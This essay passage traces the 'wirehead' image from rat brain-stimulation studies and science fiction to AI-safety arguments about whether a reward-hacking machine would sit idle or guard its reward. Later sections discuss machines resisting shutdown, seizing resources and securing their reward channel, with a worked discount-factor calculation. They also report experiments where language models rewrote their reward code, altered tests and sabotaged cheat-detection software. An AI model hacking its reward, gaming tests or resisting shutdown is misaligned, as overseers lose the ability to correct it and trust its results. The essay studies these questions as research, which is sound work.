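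The supply may be that reason. Hobson and Burroughs disagreed about almost everything, but both linked the addict's worst behaviour to running out of the drug. A person who imagines a machine with an endless supply of reward might sensibly think of an addict who has just had a dose. But that person would already have worked out that such a machine has nothing to go and look for, so the picture of the addict would illustrate the conclusion rather than lead to it.

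Some readers may know one type of addict, passive or predatory, much better than the other. A person who has read Tennyson and De Quincey but few crime reports might think of torpor first, and culture could still have taught that person to expect idleness. This claim covers fewer people but is easier to test. Researchers could ask people what the word "addict" brings to mind and, some weeks later, what they think a self-rewarding machine would do. If the image matters, people who thought of a thief should expect more trouble from the machine than people who thought of a man on a couch.

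The dope fiend isn't good evidence for the guarding view either. He steals because withdrawal hurts and heroin costs money, and a machine that can set its own reward may face neither problem.

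## From brain-stimulation experiments to the wirehead of science fiction

In the 1950s, psychologists ran a wire into a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current by pressing a lever. This reward was much easier to get than the dope fiend's heroin, and it didn't seem to weaken with use, since some rats pressed for it at the same rate for months.

These rats pressed the lever hundreds or thousands of times an hour, contrary to the idea that a free and dependable supply makes an addict idle. By 1969, however, a science fiction writer had turned the experiment into a story about a man who sits in an armchair until he starves.

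### Rats at the lever

James Olds, a young psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect by accident. In his account in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he says he had planned to explore an area of the brain that controls sleep. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) describes him using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second shocks as the animal moved around an open enclosure. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock.

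The next step was self-stimulation, in which an animal or person works a switch that sends current into their own brain. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) put rats in a small box with a lever wired to an electrode in the rat's brain. One rat, whose electrode was in the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. When they disconnected the current, the rat almost stopped pressing. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) credits their paper with transforming the study of motivation and influencing later ideas about addiction.

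Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives fuller figures from several years of this work. A rat in the box pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour even when it delivered no current, because the pedal was in the way, and five times an hour or less after that. If the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rat pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. With the best sites, a rat that had received a single shock sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its path until it hit the pedal again. Within a minute or two it was pressing once or twice a second.

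The rate of pressing depended on where the electrode was. It was about 200 presses an hour at some sites near the front of the brain. Rates of about 5,000 were common in the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and other drives. The highest rate was 7,000, in part of the midbrain.

Olds wondered whether being shut in a small box made the rats press compulsively. He therefore had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet received any current that day, so they were evidently running towards something they remembered.

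Olds also tested how much pain rats would accept to get the current. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for current put up with far more pain than rats crossing for food after a day without eating. In some cases the drive for current seemed at least twice as strong as the drive for food.

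One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Each press gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. At 2,000 presses an hour, about 52,000 presses would have delivered at most about seven hours of current, so the rat spent most of the 26 hours working to get the next shock.

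Rats with electrodes further forward sometimes behaved differently. One pressed the lever 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had access for 24 hours. Olds thought that such rats had really had enough. This result fits the idle view best, because the rat took a certain amount of free reward and left the rest. But it shows only that the rat lost interest in the lever, and such a rat can still eat, explore and look for a mate.

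### Food or current

Some rats in these experiments starved because they preferred the lever to food, as many people have heard, but the experimenters had given them very little time to eat.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, trained rats to press a lever for food in a one-hour daily session, their only chance to eat. They then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the hour at the second lever that they lost weight and could starve to death, while rats with septal electrodes generally kept feeding themselves.

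A rat that spends fifty minutes of that hour on stimulation has given up most of its eating time for the day. If both levers were available around the clock, the same fifty minutes would take up less than 4% of its day. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer tried something close to this in 1964, giving rats continuous access to stimulation for weeks, with food and water always within reach. The rats pressed the lever a great deal but also ate, slept and kept up their weight.

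The starving rats are still striking, because they kept choosing current over food they needed to survive. But they were extremely busy while they starved, although they weren't gathering resources. The boxes gave them no way to store current or stop an experimenter from unplugging the lever, so we can't tell from these studies whether a rat would have guarded its supply if it could.

### People with electrodes

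Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains before Olds made his discovery. According to HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, he operated on 26 people between 1950 and 1952. A few had epilepsy, severe pain or Parkinson's disease, but most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. At first he left the electrodes in for a few days, and later for years. Penguin Random House, which published the journalist Lone Frank's book about him, says his subjects over the next two decades included convicts, and gay men who wished to be "cured". Such patients may not have felt able to refuse, or to contradict a doctor who expected them to feel pleasure.

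In 1963, Heath described a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. The man wore a stimulator on his belt with three buttons, each connected to a different part of his brain. He pressed the button for the septal region most, and said it felt like building up to an orgasm that never came. He also used the stimulator to keep himself awake, and he reportedly improved enough to work part-time as a nightclub entertainer. His case is hard to fit into either the idle view or the guarding view.

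In the early 1970s, Heath was trying to make a patient known as B-19 heterosexual. B-19 pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested strongly when the staff disconnected him. Heath later told an interviewer that people didn't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they were feeling good, and that the current had a large effect only on those who were depressed.

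The closest human counterpart to the starving rats is a woman whom the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Surgeons had given her an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. Sometimes she begged her family to take the device away, much as Coleridge had hired porters to keep him out of druggists' shops, but she soon demanded it back.

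In the two years before the report, she also had attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity. She is therefore the best evidence from these experiments that somebody with a wire in her brain might come to resemble the inert addict, though without the contentment. She is also the only one of these subjects who tried to improve the source of the reward instead of just working the switch. One patient with severe pain can't show which of these behaviors would be typical.

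### Wanting and liking

Researchers at first assumed that the rats pressed because the current felt good. In the late 1980s the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, began to distinguish liking from wanting, which this explanation treats as the same thing. Liking is the pleasure of having a reward. Wanting, in their sense, is the pull that makes an animal go after a reward, and it can be strong even when the reward gives little pleasure.

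Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson used these reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, made no effort to eat and would starve beside a pile of food. But the rats licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they still seemed to like food even though they had stopped wanting it.

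Berridge and Valenstein reported in 1991 that stimulating the hypothalamus with electrodes made rats eat much more, but didn't make them lick their lips more at the taste of sugar. If anything, the rats showed more signs of disgust.

Olds had come across part of this puzzle in 1958, at a site where current that a rat would press for more than 1,000 times an hour also increased its eating by almost half. The reward seemed to make the animal hungrier, whereas the standard theory of the time held that rewards worked by reducing drives such as hunger. If the current mainly produces wanting, the increased eating is less strange, and so is the frantic pressing, because each shock would leave the rat wanting another. This explanation also fits the narcoleptic man's complaint that the climax never came.

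The explanation may not hold for every electrode. Some of Heath's patients reported feeling good, and a rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels. But the distinction between liking and wanting matters for the inert addict, who supposedly lies still because he likes what he has and wants nothing more. An animal that wants more after every dose never reaches that state.

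### A dead man in an armchair

Larry Niven, an American science fiction writer, first published *Death by Ecstasy* (Niven, 1969) under the title "The Organleggers". The story is set in Los Angeles in 2123. Police enter a tiny flat and find Owen Jennison, a miner from the asteroid belt, "grinning in the armchair". He has been dead so long that his face is little more than dried skin. A cord runs from a wall socket to a black cylinder sticking out of the top of his head. The cylinder is a droud, a transformer that feeds household current to the pleasure centre of an addict's brain.

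Owen has almost every feature of the inert addict. He has a month's growth of beard, he is two weeks behind on his rent, and he appears to have smiled while he starved. A detective suggests that he "didn't notice his surroundings".

The narrator, a United Nations policeman called Gil Hamilton, doesn't believe it. He spent three years mining with Owen and knows that miners from the belt guard their few keepsakes. The flat contains only new, anonymous clothes and toiletries. Owen would have hated the place, and he came to Earth without phoning his best friend.

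Gil is right to be suspicious. A gang that trades in stolen human organs murdered Owen by wiring him up and leaving him under the current to die, hoping the police would take him for another addict who hadn't bothered to eat. The killers chose this method because everyone in Niven's future knows what a current addict looks like. They disguised Owen as an idle addict, much as Holmes disguises himself in Conan Doyle's opium-den story.

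In Niven's novel *The Ringworld Engineers* (1979), the adventurer Louis Wu is an addict, first seen sitting cross-legged on the floor with a blissful smile as two intruders enter his home. But he has planned his habit. Akin (2005) explains in *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* that Louis's droud has a timer so complicated that he can't simply switch the current back on, which gives him time to eat between sessions. An alien then kidnaps him and expects to control him by controlling the droud, as the Old Man of the Mountain controlled the gate of his garden. Louis defeats the plan by giving up the wire. According to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, he is the only recovered addict in Niven's stories, and most wireheads die because they neglect their basic needs.

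Spider Robinson's story "God Is an Iron" (1979) begins with a similar discovery. A burglar breaks into a flat and finds a woman in a chair, plugged into the wall, filthy, smiling and close to death. He unplugs her and nurses her back to health. Robinson built the story into his novel *Mindkiller* (1982), in which she recovers and goes after the people who sell the equipment.

In all three works the wirehead sits still only while the current is on. Louis Wu looks after himself between sessions, and Robinson's heroine is determined and rather dangerous once she is free of the wire. But the scenes readers remember come at the start, while the wirehead is still plugged in.

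### Current without a lever

Niven's most important change to the experiment was to remove the lever. Olds's rat was busy because it had to press again after each half-second of current, whereas Owen sits idle in his armchair because his droud runs for as long as it stays plugged in. His supply is even more completely free than the one Kipling gave Misquitta, who still had to smoke his pipes.

The change makes the stillness plausible, but no one had tested it on Olds's rats, and there was already some reason for doubt. Some hypothalamic sites had puzzled psychologists because animals learned to switch the current off but not to prevent it from starting. Warren Roberts suspected that the current was rewarding at first but became unpleasant if it went on too long. In 1958 he tested 14 such sites in rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When the lever stopped giving food, half-second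 bursts of current at nine of the sites made the rats press more than usual.

If Roberts was right, a steady current at those sites would have been closer to torture than to bliss, and a rat on Niven's droud would have tried to escape it. Other sites might well have worked as Niven imagined. Niven didn't need to settle the question, because he could invent a device that never stopped being pleasant.

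Removing the lever also puts somebody else in charge of the stimulation. In Niven's *Ringworld* (1970), an alien carries a hidden device called a tasp, which stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance, so that he can subdue a much stronger companion. The tasp makes the companion harmless only for a moment. He then realises that repeated doses could make him a slave, and plans how to behave so that the alien never has a reason to use it again.

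Other writers imagined people who stayed active under stimulation, as the rats in the experiments did. In Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons give a man electrodes that deliver a pleasant shock whenever a violent seizure is about to begin. His brain learns to start more and more seizures to get more shocks, until the treatment fails and he kills people. Crichton had the same science available as Niven but invented a murderer, so the experiments didn't force science fiction writers to imagine an idle wirehead.

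### Did the opium-eater become the wirehead?

The wirehead in his armchair looks much like the opium smoker on his couch, but the resemblance doesn't show that one image came from the other. Only some of the steps between them are well documented.

Nineteenth-century opium writing influenced science fiction about drugs. Silverberg (1974), a leading science fiction novelist who knew many of the writers personally, surveyed the subject for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse in *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*. He says that those working between about 1935 and 1965 typically had no experience of any drug but alcohol, and relied partly on imagination and partly on reports by early experimenters such as De Quincey and the French poet Charles Baudelaire. He doesn't say which stories borrowed from which book.

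Several stories in the survey include a version of the inert addict. In Stanton Coblentz's "The Glowworm Flower" (1936), a plant from space gives off a scent that causes comas and "opium-like visions", and many of Earth's finest minds become addicted. In Manly Wade Wellman's "Dream-Dust from Mars" (1938), spores that merely stimulate Martians put people from Earth into long, ecstatic trances. In Frederik Pohl's "What to Do Until the Analyst Comes" (1956), a euphoric chewing gum makes a whole society indolent. Everyone says they could quit at any time if they had a reason to, but nobody has one. Pohl's chewers closely match the idle view, because they stop trying when they have nothing left to want.

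But these stories are a minority. Silverberg's bibliography lists about 75 works and sorts them by what the drug does. Only 14 involve drugs he classes as euphorics, which give simple pleasure, or panaceas, which calm the mind. In most of the others, the drug gives people visions, raises their intelligence, or lets one person control another. Even the "love lotus" in George O. Smith's *Hellflower* (1953), named after Homer's plant, heightens sensation. A regular reader of science fiction would have read about many drug-takers who travelled through time or fought aliens.

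The survey doesn't connect any of this with the wirehead. The only Niven story it includes is "The Fourth Profession" (1972), about pills from outer space. It leaves out "Death by Ecstasy", presumably because a droud isn't a drug. Niven may have read De Quincey, or Pohl, but nothing in the survey shows that either influenced him.

The link from the laboratory to science fiction is much better documented. Mike Jay, a cultural historian who has written books about drugs, published *Wireheads*, a history of attempts to join brains to machines, in October 2026 (Jay, 2026). In Nautilus' *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), he says that the word "wirehead" came into use in the 1970s for people who might become addicted to electrically stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. He traces the idea to scientific work that futurologists and science fiction writers then took up. He first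 met the word in Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix*, where it is an insult, and has also heard people use it for electronics enthusiasts.

The earlier history that Jay describes in interviews is mostly electrical and mechanical. In Unseen Histories' *An Unnatural History of Technology in the Brain with Mike Jay* (2026), he begins with James Tilly Matthews, a London tea merchant who entered the Bethlem asylum in 1797 believing that a machine was controlling his mind through a magnet in his brain. He then describes an Ohio doctor who in 1874 pushed an electrified needle into the exposed brain of a servant, Mary Rafferty. She had a seizure, fell into a coma and later died. He next discusses the CIA's mind-control experiments. Kavenna's review of the book, *Machine Yearning* (2026), adds E. V. Odle's *The Clockwork Man* (1923), which Jay considers the first novel about a machine-enhanced brain.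 Its hero has a clockwork device welded to his brain.

Opium dens play no part in this history. Jay would be likely to notice a connection, since his previous book, *Psychonauts*, was about writers and scientists who experimented with drugs. But interviews and reviews are short, so the fact that he does not mention one there is weak evidence that none exists.

One definite link with drugs is Niven's description of Owen in "Death by Ecstasy" as a "current addict". Any American reader in 1969 would have known the word "addict" from reports about heroin, which shows that Niven wanted readers to compare the wire with a drug. We can't tell from the word which kind of addict he had in mind, because the same readers had also grown up with stories about the dope fiend.

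Readers who know about the rats don't necessarily picture stillness either. Akin says that Niven's droud addicts are "the same" as laboratory rodents that will do nothing but push a lever, although the addicts have no lever. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* treats the "manically self-stimulating rat" as the popular symbol of wireheading, and says it puts people off engineered happiness. Anyone who later applied the word to a machine could therefore have pictured either the frantic rat or the man in the armchair.

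Neuroscientists have since given up the idea behind both images, that the brain has a single pleasure centre. Jay told Nautilus that they reached this conclusion two or three decades after films such as *Barbarella* had made the pleasure centre familiar. The brain has several circuits that use different chemical signals, and Berridge and Robinson's work suggests that those for wanting and liking are partly separate. By then the wirehead, who gets perfect contentment from one wire to one spot in the brain, was already well established in fiction.

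## How writers on AI use the comparison with addicts

Early writers on wireheaded machines could compare them to Olds's busy rat, Niven's dead man in the armchair, a drowsy addict or an addict who steals. Most of the main texts mention a drug user, but the writers who expect the machine to go idle seldom base their argument on one. The clearest comparison between an idle machine and a heroin addict comes from a philosopher who was arguing against it.

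### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of the idle view is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the hero of *The Big Lebowski* (1998), an unemployed man who bowls, smokes cannabis and drinks White Russians.

Bach explained the idea in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the German hackers' congress 35C3 in December 2018. His human example was a monk who spends twenty years learning to hack his own reward function and then sees no point in having children, because he can produce all the pleasure he wants in his mind. Such people leave no descendants, Bach said, so evolution selects against them. He wondered how long a machine smarter than us would serve us before it opted out. If the machine could "hold a soldering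 iron to its own brain", encrypting the reward function might not help.

Like the inert addict, Bach's monk is contented and still, and has given up family life. But he takes no drug, and he reaches his bliss through two decades of hard work.

*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet by another writer, adds the comparison with drugs. It imagines a paperclip-making AI that would "self-medicate" until it no longer cared about paperclips, and then do the machine equivalent of sipping piña coladas on a beach. The post also quotes an older version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever machine compares doing its task with finding a way out of it and chooses whichever is easier. Some machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. Lem's machines are much more like bored employees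 than addicts, and they have to keep up a deception to stay idle.

The theorem implies only that the machine will hack its reward before it attempts anything harder. The machine will then be idle only if nothing it could do afterwards is worth the effort. The theorem also ranks tasks by difficulty, but a machine that cares only about reward has no reason to avoid difficult tasks unless effort reduces its reward. One online critic asked whether the theorem assumed a lazy AI, and pointed out that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs.

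A more careful argument from the theorem's defenders is that a machine able to turn the solar system into paperclips could surely find a quicker way to the same reward, such as bribing a human to change its code or altering the memory where it stores its score. They think some form of tampering would be faster and less likely to fail than almost any catastrophic plan. Opponents reply that the machine would understand that tampering didn't really count. The defenders find this inconsistent, because if designers can give a machine a firm enough grasp of its real goal to reject every clever way of cheating, they should also be able to give it a firm grasp of "don't harm anyone", which the same opponents consider extremely hard.

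This is a good reply to people who think advanced machines will never wirehead, but it doesn't show what the machines would do after wireheading. Both sides can make their case without comparing machines to addicts.

### The alcoholic, the abstainer and the coffee drinker

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro thought a well-designed machine would avoid wireheading. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. In the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he describes a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it may discover that it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro compares this to "the rat hitting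 the lever or the alcoholic taking a drink".

In this comparison, the rat, the alcoholic and the robot all go straight for the reward, and neither the rat nor the alcoholic is idle. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* quotes a longer passage from Omohundro's 2008 paper, in which the cheating machine would "spend its time incrementing its counter". Like Olds's rats, this machine stays busy, though it has stopped doing anything useful.

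Omohundro's solution is to give the robot a goal that refers to games won in the world. Before changing itself, the robot would predict that a version that spent all day adding to its register would win fewer games, so it would reject the change. The frightening machine in the talk is therefore the one that does not behave like an addict. It resists being turned off, breaks into other computers and steals resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

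The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar point in a 2011 passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He says that some drugs powerfully change how people judge their goals, and that when people understand this, "most of them avoid those drugs". A machine whose goals concerned the outside world might likewise avoid wireheading. Tomasik (2014) adds that some agents can avoid wireheading because they are too simple to discover how to do it, and others because they are clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. He describes this argument as speculative and says that experiments with real AIs might disprove it.

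Yampolskiy is less confident. He points out that no agent can predict the effects of every change perfectly. Even a superintelligent machine that judged changes to its own goals correctly 99% of the time would make many mistakes, he argues, because it might make trillions of decisions a second. That figure overstates the risk, since few of those decisions would be about rewriting its goals. But a machine that often rewrites itself does need a very low error rate to stay the same for long.

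Yampolskiy calls drug use a classic example of human wireheading, and his list of drugs includes nicotine and caffeine as well as heroin and cocaine. Someone who compared a wireheaded machine to a coffee drinker would presumably expect it to keep working. Yampolskiy then lists several things the machine might do. It might lose interest in everything useful, use up the matter of the universe as memory for an ever larger reward number, or kill people to protect its reward channel. He evidently didn't get these predictions from the comparison with drugs, since it fits all of them about equally well.

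Yampolskiy also thinks that people take drugs because they lack a fixed goal, and that somebody with a cause as strong as Gandhi's is practically immune. In his view, people who lose or achieve a great goal are more at risk. He gives little evidence for this. His drug users are rather like Merton's retreatists, who had given up on what society told them to want. If he is right, drug users would be idle partly because they already lacked a purpose when they turned to drugs, whereas a machine built to pursue reward has a purpose from the start.

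The survey includes a real machine that went idle. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own rules to make discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it in the morning in a state he called "dead". Its new rules gave "making no errors at all" as high a value as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. This change explains why Eurisko stopped, without any need to suppose that the program felt bliss.

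### The heroin addict on both sides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws the clearest connection between the idle view and the inert addict in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says that one might think wireheading harmless because the machine would max out its reward and lose interest in the world, "rather like a heroin addict". He describes this with "turn on, tune in, drop out", the slogan Timothy Leary made famous in the 1960s to promote LSD. Within a few lines he moves from this passive addict to a predatory one, replying that even a junkie acts to secure his supply.

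The passage shows that Bostrom expected his readers to find the comparison with an inert addict natural. It is weaker evidence about how anyone came to hold the view that a wireheaded agent would do nothing, because he names nobody who reasoned that way.

Bostrom's reply rests on what the machine values, not on the comparison with a junkie. Because the machine values only its reward signal, it has a reason to use any spare resources to make the signal stronger, longer-lasting or safer. It could always build another backup system. If it ran out of ideas, it could build more computers to search for dangers it had overlooked. Collecting the reward might take very little of its time or intelligence, leaving the rest for this work. However, Bostrom assumes that the machine is already too powerful for anybody to stop. A weaker machine would have to consider whether a conspicuous building programme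 might get it switched off sooner.

In a 2021 article in The Conversation, the historian Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, who has a background in computational neuroscience, say that a machine that cheats for reward resembles "the stereotype of the human drug addict", because both skip the effort that the reward is supposed to encourage. Their example is a program that researchers were training in 2016 to play a racing game. It earned reward by picking up items along the track, so it kept circling to collect them and never finished the course.

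Moynihan and Sandberg then imagine a machine that can edit its own code and becomes a "super-junkie". They doubt that it would share the human addict's "unproductive state of stupor or inebriation", and cite Bostrom's argument that it would work to protect its reward. The Oxford researchers who described the camera-covering agent made the same exception for machines, saying that heroin impairs the addict's mind. Both articles accept the picture of the inert addict for people but reject it for machines. They did not need to accept it for people, since the heroin users Preble and Casey met in New York raised money for the drug seven days a week.

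Of these texts, the article in The Conversation has the best example of someone using idle drug-takers to predict that advanced minds would be idle. In the 1960s the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, citing Olds's experiments, speculated that hippie drug use was the beginning of a general retreat into pleasure. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, he suggested that civilisations turn inwards to meditative and intoxicated bliss instead of expanding into space. Stent was writing about societies, though, and he had hippies in mind rather than opium smokers.

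Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, discuss both addicts and idle machines but don't connect them. They describe addicts as dangerous, because craving during withdrawal may lead people to commit serious crimes for small sums. They liken the addict to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues one useless goal at everyone else's expense. Yet they say that an AI governing the world might "suddenly wirehead itself and halt".

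This halt would be harmful, because the transport, home robots and medical implants under the AI's control would probably stop or behave strangely too.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a case in which people, rather than the machine, end up motionless. A very powerful machine ordered to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains because that would be easier than building a world that suited everyone. It could make them perfectly satisfied while "lying quietly on the ground". They would be as still and contented as smokers in an opium den, without having taken a drug, but the machine would have been very active in bringing this about.

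### Grounds for idleness that need no addict

The case for idleness is stronger if the designer caps the reward. A cap on each step's reward still gives the machine a reason to make the rewards last, but the designer could also cap the whole goal, so that reaching it once is enough.

Bostrom thinks this would fail as well. A machine told to make at least a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it has something to gain by counting them again. It could go on to build more computers to check for obscure mistakes.

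His argument holds only if the machine loses almost nothing by checking. Suppose success is worth 1, the machine starts with a one in a thousand doubt that it has succeeded, and each recount halves the doubt. The first recount gains 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and so on. If the machine loses a millionth of the value of success with each recount, the ninth is still worth doing, because it gains about two millionths. The tenth would gain slightly less than a millionth, so the machine stops after nine. A cap can therefore produce an idle machine if the designers also give the machine even a very small penalty for effort.

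Short time horizons also favour idleness, because guarding is a long-term investment. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that an agent with a short time horizon, or with goals that are easy to fulfil, gains less from such investments.

Muehlhauser and Helm add a reason that concerns the agent's knowledge. In a footnote, they say that the reinforcement learning agents of the time might never become superintelligent, because an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware. Such an agent might learn that a certain action brings reward without knowing that the reward depends on a computer in a particular room, so it wouldn't guard the computer.

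A partial self-model might be enough, though. An agent that has lost its reward several times when a technician came in could learn to lock the door, even if it didn't know what a computer was. It could not learn to prevent a permanent shutdown this way, because it would never run again to use the lesson. It would have to work out that danger in advance or hear about it from someone else.

In online discussions of the Lebowski theorem, some people have suggested that a machine able to rewrite its reward could also rewrite its expectations. It could make itself certain that nobody would ever switch it off, which would be much easier than defending itself against the whole world. The usual reply is that the machine would evaluate this change using its present expectations, according to which feeling certain wouldn't stop anyone from unplugging it. A machine that plans in this way would therefore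 reject the change, but one that altered its expectations by accident might well sit idle until somebody unplugged it.

A machine that looks idle may also have arranged its defence beforehand. It could write a second program to look after its power supply and then do nothing itself, much as the wealthy young smoker in Soochow had two servants to keep his pipes filled. Anyone who watched only the idle machine would misjudge the danger.

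### How much guarding is worth

An example shows how much depends on the horizon. Suppose a machine has set its reward to 1 per step, the maximum. At each step, the chance that somebody will switch it off for good is 1% if it sits idle and 0.1% if it guards itself.

With a discount factor of γ and a chance s of surviving each step, the expected total is 1/(1 − γs).

Guarding will usually use up some of the reward. If it takes a fraction c of the reward at every step, the guarded total falls to (1 − c)/(1 − γs), with s = 0.999. Guarding is worthwhile as long as this total is more than the idle total. The last column of the table gives the largest c at which the machine would still guard.

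| Discount factor | Total if idle | Total if guarding costs nothing | Highest cost worth paying, as a share of each step's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 81.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.998 | 0.9% |

The far-sighted machine in the first row would give up four-fifths of its reward at every step to be safer. The machine in the last row would do better to stay idle if guarding took more than 0.9% of its reward. If guarding took 10%, only the first of the three machines would do it, and guarding would become the better choice at discount factors above about 0.926.

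Someone who pictures a wireheaded agent as a contented opium smoker cannot tell from that picture whether the agent would protect itself.

To tell from a machine's discount factor whether it is short-sighted, we also need to know how long each step lasts. If a step lasts one second, a machine with a discount factor of 0.999 gives most weight to rewards in the next quarter of an hour or so. A technician due tomorrow is 86,400 steps away, and the machine would give practically no weight to the rewards it stood to lose then. If a step lasts a day, the same discount factor makes the machine plan years ahead.

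### Why theorists expect guarding

Two theoretical papers support the guarding view with different arguments. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations with any it chooses. Yampolskiy reports that a reinforcement learning agent will readily use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. Ring and Orseau also supposed that the outside world could alter the agent's code. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the agent would behave exactly like one whose only task was to survive.

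The formula for the expected total helps explain this. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can't raise the reward any further. For a given discount factor, its only remaining reason to act after tampering is to increase s, its chance of surviving each step.

Ring and Orseau studied idealized mathematical agents with unlimited computing power, so their result doesn't show how soon a real machine would reach the same conclusion. An agent whose only task is survival may also have little to do if nothing threatens it.

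Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) asked how an agent would come to tamper with its reward. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. From the agent's experience, the reward might equally well depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. A capable agent could test this by putting a piece of paper with a higher number on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that controlling the camera is enough to raise it.

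From then on, their argument is close to Bostrom's. A far-sighted agent would keep using energy to secure the camera, and people need some of that energy to grow food. A critic could deny several of the argument's assumptions, including that the agent loses little by running the test and that it has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list short-sighted planning among the designs that might avoid the problem, which agrees with the last row of the table.

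Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, discuss reward hacking more generally. They accept that most known examples are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex world tends to cause a catastrophe, and they prove this under certain conditions. If they are right, the harmless examples seen so far are little reassurance that more capable systems will be safe.

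Companies that want machines to run long projects have commercial reasons to build ones that plan far ahead and understand their own hardware. These abilities would remove two of the reasons a wireheaded machine might be idle. Companies may have less reason to build machines that ignore how much effort they use, since a machine that takes effort into account is cheaper to run.

### Models that can reach their own reward

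In the experiments closest to wireheading, the agents remained active. The models that graded themselves in Africa and Ting's study inflated their grades but kept producing answers, and Metoyer's agents wandered around their grid after resetting their needs.

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. Altering the tests looks like a small attempt to guard the reward, but seven trials are very few, and each was too short to show what the model would have done with a reward it could keep.

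Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a larger effect in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the test program early and made it report success. Once the model had learned to cheat, they asked it to help write software to detect such cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

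This roughly fits the guarding view, since a good detector would threaten the model's easy reward. But another result from the same study suggests a different explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of its other bad behaviour disappeared. If the model had sabotaged detectors purely to protect its reward, permission to cheat would not have removed its reason to do so. The researchers think the model had instead learned to associate cheating with misbehaviour in general.

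No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the two views directly. A direct test would give a capable model lasting control of its reward, a real risk of losing that control and a way to reduce the risk. Researchers could then vary how far ahead the model plans and see whether it switches from idling to guarding its control at about the point the formula predicts. A grid world like Metoyer's would be enough for a first attempt if researchers added a switch that could disable the reset and a door that could protect it.

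There also seems to be no published study of what people expect a wireheaded machine to do. Philosophers have surveyed people about whether they would want to plug into, or stay plugged into, Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked. In these surveys, the philosophers didn't ask whether someone already inside would lie still or get up to guard the plug, and they didn't compare people's answers with their beliefs about addicts.
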